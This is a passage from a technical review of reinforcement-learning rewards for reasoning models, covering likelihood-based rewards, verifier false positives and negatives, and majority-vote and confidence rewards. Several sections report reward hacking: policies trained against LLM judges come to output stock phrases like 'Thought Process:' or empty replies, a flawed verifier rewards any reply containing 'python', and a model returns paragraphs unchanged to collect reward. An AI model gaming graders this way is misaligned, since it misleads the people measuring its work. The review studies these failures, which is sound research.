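A model that gives each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9 predicts the text very well, yet the probability of the whole text is $0.9^{200}$, or about 7 in 10 billion. VeriFree's reward is then almost zero, as with the proofs in Meta's comparison. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore the size of the reasoning term, but the product of probabilities would still be too sensitive to small differences. If another trace raised every token's probability from 0.9 to 0.91, its reward would be about nine times as large, and it would receive most of the credit in its group. Zhou and colleagues avoided the problem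 by keeping only questions with very short answers.

### Five ways to combine token probabilities

Let $c_i$ be the probability of the $i$-th token of the reference answer, given the question, the trace and the reference tokens before it. If the answer has $T$ tokens, the reward is some function $R = f(c_1, \dots, c_T)$. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Native Reasoning Models*, derive the gradient for any smooth $f$. The chain rule and the identity $\nabla c_i = c_i \nabla \log c_i$ give

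$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \sum_{i=1}^{T} c_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial c_i}\, \nabla_\theta \log c_i\Big].$$

The choice of $f$ therefore sets both the reward for the trace and the weight of each answer token, $c_i\, \partial f / \partial c_i$. For the product, the derivative with respect to $c_i$ is the product of all the other probabilities, or $R/c_i$, so every token has weight $R$. For the sum of logarithms, the derivative is $1/c_i$, so every token has weight 1. For the geometric mean, the derivative is $R/(T c_i)$, so every token has weight $R/T$. For the arithmetic mean, the derivative is $1/T$, so each token has weight $c_i/T$, which is proportional to its own probability.

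| Aggregate | Trace reward $R$ | Weight of token $i$ | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_j c_j$ | $R$ | VeriFree |
| Sum of logarithms | $\sum_j \log c_j$ | 1 | LaTRO, simple JEPO |
| Geometric mean | $(\prod_j c_j)^{1/T}$ | $R/T$ | Native Reasoning Training |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_j c_j$ | $c_i/T$ | RLPR (trace reward only) |
| Weighted sum | $\sum_j w_j c_j$ | $w_i c_i$ | Native Reasoning Training |

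All traces for one question are scored on the same $T$ reference tokens, so summing or averaging the same quantities over those tokens gives identical advantages under GRPO. Dividing by $T$ still matters for the reference-answer term, which GRPO does not rescale.

### Synonyms and easy tokens

Yu and colleagues argue for the arithmetic mean with the example of a three-token answer. Its tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one trace, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another.

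| Aggregate | First token at 0.01 | First token at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.0063 | 0.0315 |
| Sum of logarithms | −5.07 | −3.46 |
| Geometric mean | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Neither trace makes the first token likely, but the product is five times as large for the second trace, while the arithmetic mean is almost the same for both. Yu and colleagues consider the mean's stability an advantage because a low probability may only reflect wording. If the reference begins with "physician" and the model was about to write "doctor", the trace may be good, and it still earns credit under the mean for the rest of the answer.

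The same tolerance is a weakness when the improbable token carries the meaning. For example, if each word in the answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is one token, the first five might each have a probability of 0.95 and the last one 0.01 after a trace that settles on Sydney. The arithmetic mean is then 0.79, compared with 0.95 after a correct trace, while the geometric mean is 0.44. If the answer had 50 tokens and only that one was improbable, the arithmetic mean would be 0.93 and the geometric mean 0.87. The improbable token's effect on both means shrinks as the answer gets longer, but it shrinks faster for the arithmetic mean.

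The token weights have a similar effect on the reference-answer term. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that each token has one adjustable number that sets its log-odds. For probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, the arithmetic mean pushes the tokens up by 0.003, 0.07 and 0.03, so the token the model gets wrong gets the smallest push. With the geometric mean, the pushes are 0.061, 0.018 and 0.006.

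### Subtracting the score without reasoning

Some reference answers are easy to guess from the question alone, and a high reward then says little about the trace. RLPR therefore also computes $r'$, the mean probability of the answer's tokens when the model gets no reasoning at all, and uses the reward

$$\hat{r} = \operatorname{clip}(r - r',\, 0,\, 1),$$

where clipping replaces any negative difference with zero.

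Under GRPO, subtracting $r'$ has no effect by itself, because $r'$ is the same for every trace on a question and disappears when the trainer subtracts the group's mean reward. Only the clipping changes the advantages. Suppose four traces score 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answer's score without reasoning, $r'$, is 0.4.

| Mean probability $r$ | Advantage from $r$ | Clipped reward $\hat{r}$ | Advantage from $\hat{r}$ |
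|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.2 | 1.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | −0.39 | 0 | −0.90 |
| 0.1 | −1.43 | 0 | −0.90 |

Clipping gives the same reward, zero, to every trace that is worse than no reasoning. This also removes one incentive to stop reasoning. Without clipping, an empty trace would score 0.4 here and beat both harmful traces, whereas with clipping all three score zero. But the model learns nothing about reasoning from a question when every trace does harm. This may be common for long answers, since the untrained models in Meta's comparison predicted proofs better without a trace.

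RLPR also drops questions whose rewards have a low standard deviation. Trainers who use binary rewards often drop questions that the model always or never solves, but continuous rewards have no such clear cases. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences, so rewards of 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.96 yield the same advantages as 0, 0, 0 and 1. RLPR bases the threshold for dropping a question on a moving average because the typical spread changes during training.

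### RLPR's results

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 77,000 questions from subjects other than mathematics, with eight replies per question. The model's average score on seven tests rose from 40.9% to 53.6%, compared with 52.6% for the rule-based reward and 49.4% for their rerun of VeriFree.

RLPR's one-point lead over the rule-based reward is not strong evidence that the mean probability is a better signal. The difference ranged from 3.2 points in RLPR's favour on TheoremQA, about 750 science problems that require theorems, to 1.4 points against it on the 2024 AIME. The lead was larger with Llama-3.1-8B, at 42.3% to 38.5%. But the rule-based run on Llama used no filtering, because filtering would have removed more than 90% of the questions, so the reward was probably not the only difference between the runs.

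A direct check of the reward is more convincing. Human annotators marked eight replies to each of 100 questions, half mathematical and half general, and Yu and colleagues measured how often each reward ranked a correct reply above a wrong one. On mathematics, the rate was 95% for the rule-based verifier and 92% for General Reasoner's verifier model. On general questions, the rates were only 61% and 69%. The mean probability did better than the verifier model on both sets, even when it was computed by a Qwen2.5 model with only 0.5 billion parameters.

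The mean-probability reward helped less clearly where rule-based rewards already work well. On mathematical training data, adding it to the rule-based reward raised accuracy on TheoremQA from 44.8% to 48.8% but lowered accuracy on Minerva from 50.0% to 49.0%.

Yu and colleagues also removed RLPR's components one at a time.

| Version | TheoremQA | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.4 | 37.6 |
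| Full RLPR | 55.4 | 56.5 |
| Without subtraction and clipping | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| Without filtering | 52.5 | 55.1 |
| Sequence likelihood instead of the mean | 33.5 | 34.2 |

Replacing the mean did far more damage than the other changes and left the model worse than before training. It is unclear whether this run used the product of the token probabilities or their geometric mean. Yu and colleagues' formula for the likelihood takes the $T$-th root of the product, which gives the geometric mean. But their explanation fits only the plain product. They say that a token probability of $10^{-4}$ instead of $10^{-5}$ makes the reward ten times as large, whereas in a 13-token answer the root would reduce that factor to 1.2. If the run used the geometric mean, its failure is hard to reconcile with what Wang and colleagues found.

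### Native Reasoning Training

Wang and colleagues compared all five aggregates in one framework, Native Reasoning Training (NRT). They trained three pretrained models on 200,000 examples from Tulu 3, an open collection of instructions and replies. The reference answers averaged 416 tokens, compared with about 13 in RLPR's data. More than a third of the examples were mathematical, and many of the answers probably include some working, given their length.

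Their weighted sums give more weight to tokens that the model finds hard without reasoning. If $b_i$ is the probability of token $i$ after an empty trace, the weight is proportional to either $1/b_i$ or $-\log b_i$. Suppose a trace raises one token from $b_i = 0.05$ to 0.5 and another from $b_i = 0.9$ to 1. With the arithmetic mean, the first improvement earns 4.5 times as much reward as the second. The ratio is 81 with weights of $1/b_i$ and 128 with $-\log b_i$. The two schemes differ sharply on very unlikely tokens. Under $1/b_i$, a token at 0.0001 gets 500 times the weight of one at 0.05, so a single odd word can dominate the reward. Under $-\log b_i$, it gets only about three times the weight.

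The table gives the published averages over nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, programming and instruction following.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Sum of logarithms (their JEPO) | 34.1 | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| Product (their VeriFree) | 35.2 | 45.1 | 48.1 |
| Arithmetic mean (their RLPR) | 35.7 | 43.7 | 50.8 |
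| Geometric mean | 37.3 | 47.0 | 54.9 |
| Weighted sum, $1/b_i$ | 38.0 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| Weighted sum, $-\log b_i$ | 39.9 | 46.3 | 56.2 |

For the Llama models, these averages are roughly two points higher than the mean of the nine published scores. The recalculated averages for the 8-billion-parameter model are 54.5 with the $-\log b_i$ weights, 48.8 with the arithmetic mean and 43.3 after supervised fine-tuning, so the order stays the same. Much of the improvement came from mathematics. On GSM8K, that model scored 29.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 65.0% with the arithmetic mean and 76.0% with the $-\log b_i$ weights.

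### Short, repetitive reasoning under the arithmetic mean

Wang and colleagues also tracked the traces during training. With the arithmetic mean, traces quickly became short and repetitive in both Llama models, and a language model judge gave their reasoning low scores. With the geometric mean and the weighted sums, traces stayed long and varied, and their scores held steady or rose. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to easy tokens, since a trivial trace can earn a decent reward by making a few predictable words slightly more likely.

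In RLPR's own training, by contrast, replies grew steadily longer. The most obvious difference is the length of the reference answers, since a 13-token answer has few easy tokens to exploit. But Wang and colleagues' baseline also differs from the published method. They describe their versions of earlier methods as instances of their own framework, whose gradient always includes the reference-answer term. By that description, their RLPR trains on each answer token with a weight of $c_i/T$, although RLPR's published gradient omits the term and they do not explicitly say they added it. They also mention RLPR's clipping but not its filtering when describing the baseline. The results are therefore better evidence about the arithmetic mean on long answers than about RLPR as published.

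Changing the aggregate also changes how strongly the model trains on the answer, because GRPO rescales the reward for the trace but not the token weights. For a 416-token answer, the weights add up to 416 with the sum of logarithms and to less than 1 with either mean. The fairest comparison is therefore between the two means, and the geometric mean performed better on all three models.

The reason for its success is less certain. Wang and colleagues argue that a single token with a probability near zero collapses the geometric mean, which forces the model to predict every token well. That is true of short answers, but in a 416-token answer, lowering one token's probability from 0.9 to 0.01 reduces the geometric mean by only about 1%. The same change reduces an arithmetic mean of 0.9 by about 0.2%, so the geometric mean is still more sensitive.

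On the tokens where the fine-tuned model was most uncertain, training with $1/b_i$ weights raised the probability of the reference token by up to 15% relative to that model. The geometric mean produced almost no improvement on these tokens, yet it had the better average on two of the three models, so better predictions of the hardest tokens can't fully explain the results.

### Rewarding the tokens that reasoning affects

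A token can be hard to predict even when it doesn't depend on the reasoning. *Direct Reasoning Optimization* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead selects tokens by how much their probability changes from one reasoning trace to another.

They start from a calculation of how long answers dilute the reward. Suppose one token in $T$ depends on the reasoning and its score differs by $\delta$ between good and bad traces, while the scores of the other tokens fluctuate independently with standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The average over all tokens then differs by $\delta/T$, and its noise is about $\sigma_0/\sqrt{T}$. After GRPO's normalisation, the signal is roughly

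$$\frac{\delta/T}{\sigma_0/\sqrt{T}} = \frac{\delta}{\sigma_0 \sqrt{T}}.$$

If $\delta$ is ten times $\sigma_0$, this ratio is 2 for a 25-token answer and 0.5 for a 400-token answer. When the fluctuations are positively correlated, the ratio falls faster, in proportion to $1/T$. Taking logarithms does not help, because the uninformative tokens still add noise.

The method, DRO for short, samples 16 traces and measures the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of each reference token's log-probability across them. In its original form, its Reasoning Reflection Reward is

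$$\sum_{j=1}^{T} w(\sigma_j)\Big[\log \pi_\theta(y^*_j \mid x, z, y^*_{<j}) - \log \pi_\theta(y^*_j \mid x, z_{\text{mask}}, y^*_{<j})\Big],$$

where $w$ increases with $\sigma_j$ and $z_{\text{mask}}$ is a trace with its content masked. An obscure name that the model never predicts would get a large weight in NRT's weighted sums but little weight here, because no trace makes a difference to it.

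The subtraction is meant to deal with tokens that are easy to predict from earlier parts of the answer. If the reference is "Lionel Messi", a bad trace may make "Lionel" unlikely, but after "Lionel", "Messi" is likely whatever the trace. But as in RLPR, subtracting the same amount for every trace doesn't change the advantage. The weights already solve most of the problem, since a word that is likely after every trace has a small $\sigma_j$.

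Xu and colleagues tested the reward mainly on ParaRev, where a model revises a paragraph of a scientific paper in response to reviewers. In their first experiments, with a 14-billion-parameter model, an unweighted log-probability reward cut the traces to fewer than 100 tokens. With DRO's weighted reward, the traces grew from about 1,000 tokens to more than 2,500.

Later experiments separated the effect of the weights from that of clipping, without filtering or other safeguards. For ParaRev and RaR-Medicine (medical questions), the score is the percentage of comparisons a model won against its untrained version, with a language model as judge. ContractNLI, a test of reading contracts, is scored by F1, which combines precision and recall. FinQA, a set of financial calculations, is scored by accuracy. The FinQA experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, and the others used one with 14 billion.

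| Reward | ParaRev | RaR-Medicine | ContractNLI | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 54.3 | 52.3 | 78.2 | 66.8 |
| With clipping | 55.1 | 53.4 | 79.2 | 66.7 |
| With clipping and token weights | 57.8 | 54.2 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| Average answer length (tokens) | 258 | 116 | 1,204 | 6 |

The weights helped least on FinQA's very short answers, which fits the dilution argument. They also sped up training on ParaRev, where the weighted reward took 96 steps to match the best result that the mean probability reached in 288.

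But a word whose probability varies between traces isn't necessarily important. If some traces use "doctor" and others "physician", the reference word's probability will vary for reasons unrelated to correctness, and the weights will amplify the sensitivity to wording that RLPR is meant to suppress. The weights can also magnify small differences once all the traces score about the same. Without filtering, training eventually collapsed with both rewards, slightly earlier with the weighted one.

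On ParaRev, the collapsed model returned the paragraph unchanged and still received a high reward, presumably because most of a revised paragraph repeats the original. Xu and colleagues addressed this with yes-or-no checks that a language model derives from the question and the reference answer. The trainer discards a group of replies if all of them fail the basic requirements. Filtering raised the win rate on ParaRev from 57.8% to 59.8%, and the complete method with these checks reached 63.7%. Much of the complete method's advantage on this task therefore comes from an outside judge rather than the likelihood reward.

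DRO's filter resembles RLPR's but measures the spread only on the 10% of tokens that vary most. With the same weighted reward, RLPR's filter reached 58.6% on ParaRev, 1.2 points less than DRO's filter.

### Scoring the steps of a trace

All these rewards give a whole trace one score based on the final answer. Zhong, Liu and colleagues' *P2S* (Probabilistic Process Supervision) also uses likelihood to score the steps along the way. It first needs a chain of reasoning to compare with. The model sees the question and the reference answer and writes several candidate chains, and the trainer keeps the chain that makes the reference answer most likely.

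It then cuts each ordinary trace into equal steps. After step $i$, it takes the trace so far, $p_i$, and measures how much this makes the rest of the chosen chain more likely. The chain can continue from any point $t$, and the best continuation counts:

$$r_i = \max_t \Big[\log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, p_i) - \log \pi_\theta(s_t \mid x, p_{\text{mask}})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the part of the chain from point $t$ onwards and $p_{\text{mask}}$ is a masked version of the trace so far. Here the subtraction does real work, because the amount depends on the continuation and can change which one wins. The last step instead earns the log-probability of the reference answer. A weighted average combines the steps and counts later ones more, which gives the model room to explore and correct itself early on.

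P2S uses this stepwise score only when every reply in a group is wrong, and uses the ordinary outcome reward otherwise. Binary rewards provide no signal when every reply is wrong, but the stepwise score can still favour a failed attempt that began well over one that went wrong immediately.

Zhong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on DROP, a reading test that requires counting and arithmetic, and on open-ended medical questions. All the reinforcement learning methods below began with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy averaged over three language-model judges.

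| Method | DROP | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.5 | 21.8 |
| VeriFree | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| DRO | 66.7 | 20.9 |
| RLPR | 67.6 | 22.9 |
| GRPO with a word-overlap reward | 68.4 | 22.4 |
| P2S | 70.7 | 24.3 |

Each test has 2,000 questions, so P2S's lead on DROP is probably real. A simple word-overlap reward also beat all three earlier likelihood methods on DROP. None of the methods improved much on the medical questions. The RLPR baseline is again doubtful, because Zhong and colleagues define its reward as a sum of log-probabilities rather than a mean of probabilities.

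The effect of the stepwise score depended heavily on how the reference chain was chosen and how the steps were weighted. Without the score, accuracy on DROP was 68.4%. Adding it with a randomly chosen reference chain lowered accuracy to 66.2%, and adding it with equal weights for all steps gave 68.0%.

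## When the reference is one of several right answers, wrong or missing

A likelihood reward measures how probable one particular string is after a trace. This works well if the string is correct and the model would write the answer in the same form. Many datasets don't meet these conditions, and some have no reference answers.

### Several correct forms

Suppose a question has the reference answer 8/5, which the model may also write as 1.6 or as a LaTeX fraction. After a sound trace, the model writes 8/5 with probability 0.30, 1.6 with probability 0.60, the LaTeX fraction with probability 0.05 and a wrong answer with probability 0.05. After a weaker trace, it writes 8/5 or the wrong answer 5/8, each with probability 0.50.

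A verifier that accepts all three forms gives the sound trace an average reward of 0.95 and the weaker trace 0.50. VeriFree gives the sound trace 0.30 and the weaker trace 0.50, so in a group of these two traces it would make the sound one less likely.

The effect on the answer is just as large. We assume that each possible answer has its own adjustable score and that a softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The table shows how strongly each objective pushes these scores after the sound trace.

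| Answer | Probability | Push from the likelihood of 8/5 | Push from the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/5 | 0.30 | +0.21 | +0.015 |
| 1.6 | 0.60 | −0.18 | +0.030 |
| LaTeX fraction | 0.05 | −0.015 | +0.0025 |
| Wrong answer | 0.05 | −0.015 | −0.0475 |

The likelihood objective pushes each competing answer down in proportion to its probability, so it pushes 1.6 down twelve times as hard as the wrong answer.

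The problem shrinks if the dataset follows a convention the model can learn. Once the model writes such answers as fractions, like 8/5, the sound trace earns nearly full reward. But if half the references are decimals and half are fractions, and nothing in the questions shows which form is expected, even perfect reasoning earns about half the full reward on average.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much VeriFree improves when it is trained on equivalent answers as well as the reference. They sampled answers to about 12,000 MATH problems from an 8-billion-parameter model and kept those that a rule-based verifier accepted. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with VeriFree, once on the original references and once on the larger sets of answers. The extra answers only slightly improved results on four mathematics tests. But answers in MATH are short, so the experiment is weak evidence about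 subjects where a correct answer can take many forms. It also used a verifier to find the equivalent answers, although VeriFree is meant to work without one.

In theory, the remedy is to replace $p(z)$ with the total probability of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of acceptable answers, $\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$. Tang and colleagues point out that computing this sum requires listing every acceptable answer, which is demanding and sometimes impossible. A binary reward estimates the same sum without a list by sampling one answer and checking it, but this introduces the sampling noise that VeriFree removes.

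### Partly checkable answers

Rule-based verifiers accept only some correct answers. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, rules for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of right ones. On general science questions, the figure falls to between 35% and 58%. The acceptance rate also depends on the verifier's settings. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference.

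Reference answers can still help where rules cannot check the answer, as with about 40% of the answers in Numina. One such answer is the whole statement that $x^2 + (a-1)x + 1 \geq 0$ for every real $x$. When Tang and colleagues had a language model reconsider the answers their algebra program rejected, measured accuracy rose by about 25%.

JEPO's advantage under this more lenient grading was clearest on the uncheckable questions, and the method that switches between JEPO and the binary reward also had this advantage. But the binary reward improved accuracy on those questions too, so some of what the model learned from the checkable questions carried over.

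The likelihood of the reference answers rose under JEPO but not under the binary reward. Tang and colleagues explain that training with a verifier raises the total probability of acceptable answers without favouring the one in the dataset. In the earlier example, a model that always wrote 1.6 would get full reward from a verifier while assigning 8/5 zero probability.

### Verifier models and how policies exploit them

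A language model given the reference answer can recognise more of the acceptable answers than a rule can. Su and colleagues compared the judgments of Qwen2.5-72B with those of OpenAI's GPT-4o on school mathematics and college exam questions. The two models' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was above 0.86 on both.

They then trained a smaller verifier by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 160,000 of the large model's judgments, collected while a policy of the same size learned from them. The policy had reached 58.8% accuracy on school mathematics with an untrained verifier of that size, compared with 62.7% with the 72-billion-parameter verifier. The new verifier can also give a soft reward, the probability of the token that marks an answer as correct. A crude soft reward based on word overlap with the reference lowered the policy's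 accuracy on school mathematics from 43.4% to 41.7%.

Agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee that a verifier will stay reliable during training, because the policy can find replies that the verifier wrongly accepts. *Checking the Checkers* describes an attack by Zhao and colleagues, who submitted single symbols or stock opening phrases instead of answers. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and GPT-4o 14.6%. When they trained a policy against a vulnerable judge, 94% of its replies became "Thought Process:". In a separate experiment by Li and colleagues, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty replies.

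Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the judge to reject the tokens it had wrongly accepted. This prevented the collapses, but a new search found other tokens that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time. TinyV limits the risk by running a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier only on answers that the rule-based verifier has rejected. It raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by 6%. VeriFree avoids these false acceptances but rejects correct answers written in a different form from the reference, which *Checking the Checkers* describes as trading one type of error for the other.

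### The gradient under random errors

Let $R$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\tilde{R}$ be the reward that a faulty verifier assigns. The false-positive rate $\rho^+$ is the chance that it accepts a wrong answer, and the false-negative rate $\rho^-$ is the chance that it rejects a right one. If nothing else about the reply affects these chances, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde{R} \mid R] = \rho^+ + \lambda R, \qquad \lambda = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

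Statisticians call $\lambda$ Youden's index. Putting this reward into the policy gradient gives

$$\mathbb{E}_o\big[\tilde{R}(o)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x)\big] = \rho^+ \cdot 0 + \lambda\, \nabla_\theta J(\theta).$$

The constant $\rho^+$ drops out for the same reason a baseline does, leaving the correct gradient multiplied by $\lambda$. The expected gradient therefore points in the correct direction as long as $\lambda$ is positive, that is, when the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, it is 70% as long as the correct gradient. It is zero when $\lambda = 0$ and points in the opposite direction when $\lambda$ is negative.

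GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which depends on the errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) show that the average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by $\lambda / \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the faulty rewards. The table gives this gap for a perfect verifier and for two verifiers with $\lambda = 0.7$, at different success rates.

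| Verifier | 1% success | 50% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 10.05 | 2.00 | 10.05 |
| 30% false negatives | 8.40 | 1.47 | 1.52 |
| 30% false positives | 1.52 | 1.47 | 8.40 |

False positives do far more damage on hard questions, where the few right answers compete with many wrong ones that the verifier accepted, while false negatives do more damage on questions the model has nearly mastered. In Rad and colleagues' idealised model of training, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks as $1/t^2$ over training time $t$ if the verifier accepts every right answer, but only as $1/t$ if it rejects some.

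The same theory predicts that any verifier with a positive $\lambda$ leads to the same final accuracy, given enough time. Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors in the rewards. Accuracy rose when $\lambda$ was positive and fell when it was negative. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the model reached 16.0% with mostly false negatives and 14.6% with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors. These runs lasted only two passes through the data, so slower learning also meant lower accuracy when training ended. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a penalty for drifting from the starting model can make the lower accuracy permanent.

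The index also describes guessing on multiple-choice questions. Suppose sound reasoning always leads to the right option and faulty reasoning leads to a random one. With four options, the false-positive rate for the reasoning is 25%, so $\lambda$ is 0.75. With ten options, $\lambda$ is 0.9. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) points out that plausible wrong options also help, because they draw faulty reasoning away from the correct choice.

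### Wrong references and exploitable errors

A wrong reference answer breaks the assumption that the verifier's errors are random, because the verifier makes the same mistake on every reply to that question. The harm depends on whether the model ever gives that wrong answer. If a typing error turns 8/5 into 8/57, no reply is likely to match, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. If the reference is instead 5/8, which a model could easily give by mistake, the verifier rewards that mistake and rejects the right answer.

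*Checking the Checkers* covers work by Zhu and colleagues, who used the model's own mistakes as wrong references. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the references came from these mistakes and 9.8 points lower when all of them did. About 16% of these "wrong" answers were actually right, because the original reference was incomplete or the checker had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. Likelihood rewards carry a similar risk, which is greater under JEPO than under VeriFree because JEPO keeps training on improbable references.

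A verifier's errors can also depend on something in the reply that the policy controls. Egashira and colleagues built a verifier that accepted any reply containing the word "python", and the model's accuracy on arithmetic fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. Youden's index can be misleadingly high at first in such cases. If 1% of wrong replies initially contain the word, the false-positive rate is 1% and $\lambda$ is 0.99. But every reply with the word earns full reward, so such replies become more common, and $\lambda$ falls to zero once all wrong replies contain it. A trigger that worked only half the time gave too little advantage for the model to learn it.

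The survey concludes that models can tolerate many random errors, but an exploitable error can ruin training even if it is rare at first. When Lv and colleagues reversed every reward on 40% of the training questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, so this tolerance varies between models.

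### Trusting only the rejections

Some checks are reliable in only one direction. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes a few tests may still be wrong. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured this for replies from Qwen3-4B before training.

| Questions and check | Rejected replies that were wrong | Accepted replies that were wrong | Wrong replies that the check caught |
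|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, public tests | 100% | 20.7% | 91.3% |
| TACO, public tests | 100% | 64.5% | 87.9% |
| ZebraLogic, constraint checks | 100% | 73.0% | 34.8% |
| OlympiadBench, the model's own review | 95.8% | 46.3% | 12.5% |

The public tests never reject a right program, so the last column is also their Youden's index. The index for TACO is 0.88, but almost two thirds of the accepted programs are wrong because right programs are so rare. By the earlier derivation, ordinary reinforcement learning should still work with these tests unless the model learns to exploit them.

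Negative-Only Policy Optimization (NOPO) lowers the probability of rejected replies and doesn't reinforce accepted ones. The penalty weakens once a reply is less likely than it was under a fixed reference model. Lowering the probability of failures doesn't by itself indicate what the model should write instead, so NOPO also multiplies the update from each group of replies by the share that passed. It therefore ignores groups in which every reply failed.

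The table gives average pass@16 over five tests of programming, logic and mathematics.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.9 | 48.9 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.9 | 48.3 | 52.1 |

GRPO improved both models despite the false acceptances, as the index predicts. NOPO's larger gains may come from avoiding shortcuts. But pass@16 also favours a model that tries different approaches, and methods that don't reinforce particular replies may preserve that variety.

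### Majority votes

Without a reference answer, a trainer can use the model's own most common answer as the label. Zuo and colleagues introduced this approach in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). The model answers each question many times, and replies that agree with the most common answer receive a reward of 1. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on the 2024 AIME questions, without their answers, raised its accuracy on the same questions from 12.9% to 40.2%.

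*Checking the Checkers* reports that only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, while 92% of the rewards were. This can happen because a wrong reply usually differs from a wrong majority answer and so correctly gets no reward. But a high share of correct rewards doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. For example, 16 replies to one question might include one right answer, three copies of the same wrong answer and twelve other wrong answers, all different. The majority label is wrong, yet 12 of the 16 rewards are correct. The false-positive rate is 3/15, the false-negative rate is 1 and $\lambda$ is −0.2, so the update makes the most common wrong answer more likely.

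On a question where the majority is right, $\lambda$ is 1, so whether the method helps overall depends on how often the model's most common answer is correct. That share can fall during training. In one run the survey describes, the accuracy of the rewards dropped from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

### The sharpening argument

Zhou and colleagues describe majority-vote training as a form of sharpening, which shifts probability towards the answers a model already favours. The simplest version squares each answer's probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. Rewarding each answer with its log-probability under the current model and subtracting a Kullback–Leibler penalty of equal weight would give exactly this update.

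| Answer | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 87% if A is correct and falls from 30% to 11% if B is correct. The calculation is the same in both cases because the reward depends only on the question and the model, not on the answer key. A reward that uses a reference answer can mark the model's most frequent answer as wrong.

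Sharpening can still be useful, because it makes a model succeed more reliably on problems it already solves in, say, half its attempts. If training on one question didn't affect the others, accuracy could rise at most to the share of questions on which the model's most frequent answer is right. In practice, training on one question can change the most frequent answer to another, for better or worse. *Checking the Checkers* pools results for three models, and they fit the pessimistic side of the argument. Single-attempt accuracy stayed level or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%.

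### Confidence and gradient norms

Some rewards measure the model's confidence directly, so they don't need answers that a program can extract and count. INTUITOR, for example, computes its reward from the model's own token probabilities. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose another measure, VIGOR, in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*. They calculate the gradient that would make each reply more likely and reward replies for which this gradient is small.

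In the earlier examples with one adjustable number, this gradient is $1 - p$, so the most probable answer has the smallest gradient and VIGOR is another confidence reward. In a large model, the answer with the smallest gradient can differ from the most probable one, but the reward still contains no outside information about which answer is right.

The gradient of the average token loss also shrinks as replies get longer. In Wen and colleagues' measurements, its norm fell from about 180 for replies of 250 tokens to about 90 for replies of 1,000. They multiply the norm by the square root of the number of tokens, which removes the trend. Without this correction, replies grew much longer during training and accuracy collapsed. They then rank the replies in each group by the corrected norm and space the rewards evenly from −1 for the largest to 1 for the smallest.

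They trained two Qwen2.5 base models on MATH. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests and two programming tests.

| Model and tests | Before training | True answers | INTUITOR | VIGOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, mathematics | 48.3 | 59.2 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| 7B, mathematics | 42.6 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 69.8 |
| 3B, programming | 17.0 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| 7B, programming | 9.7 | 31.5 | 38.5 | 40.4 |

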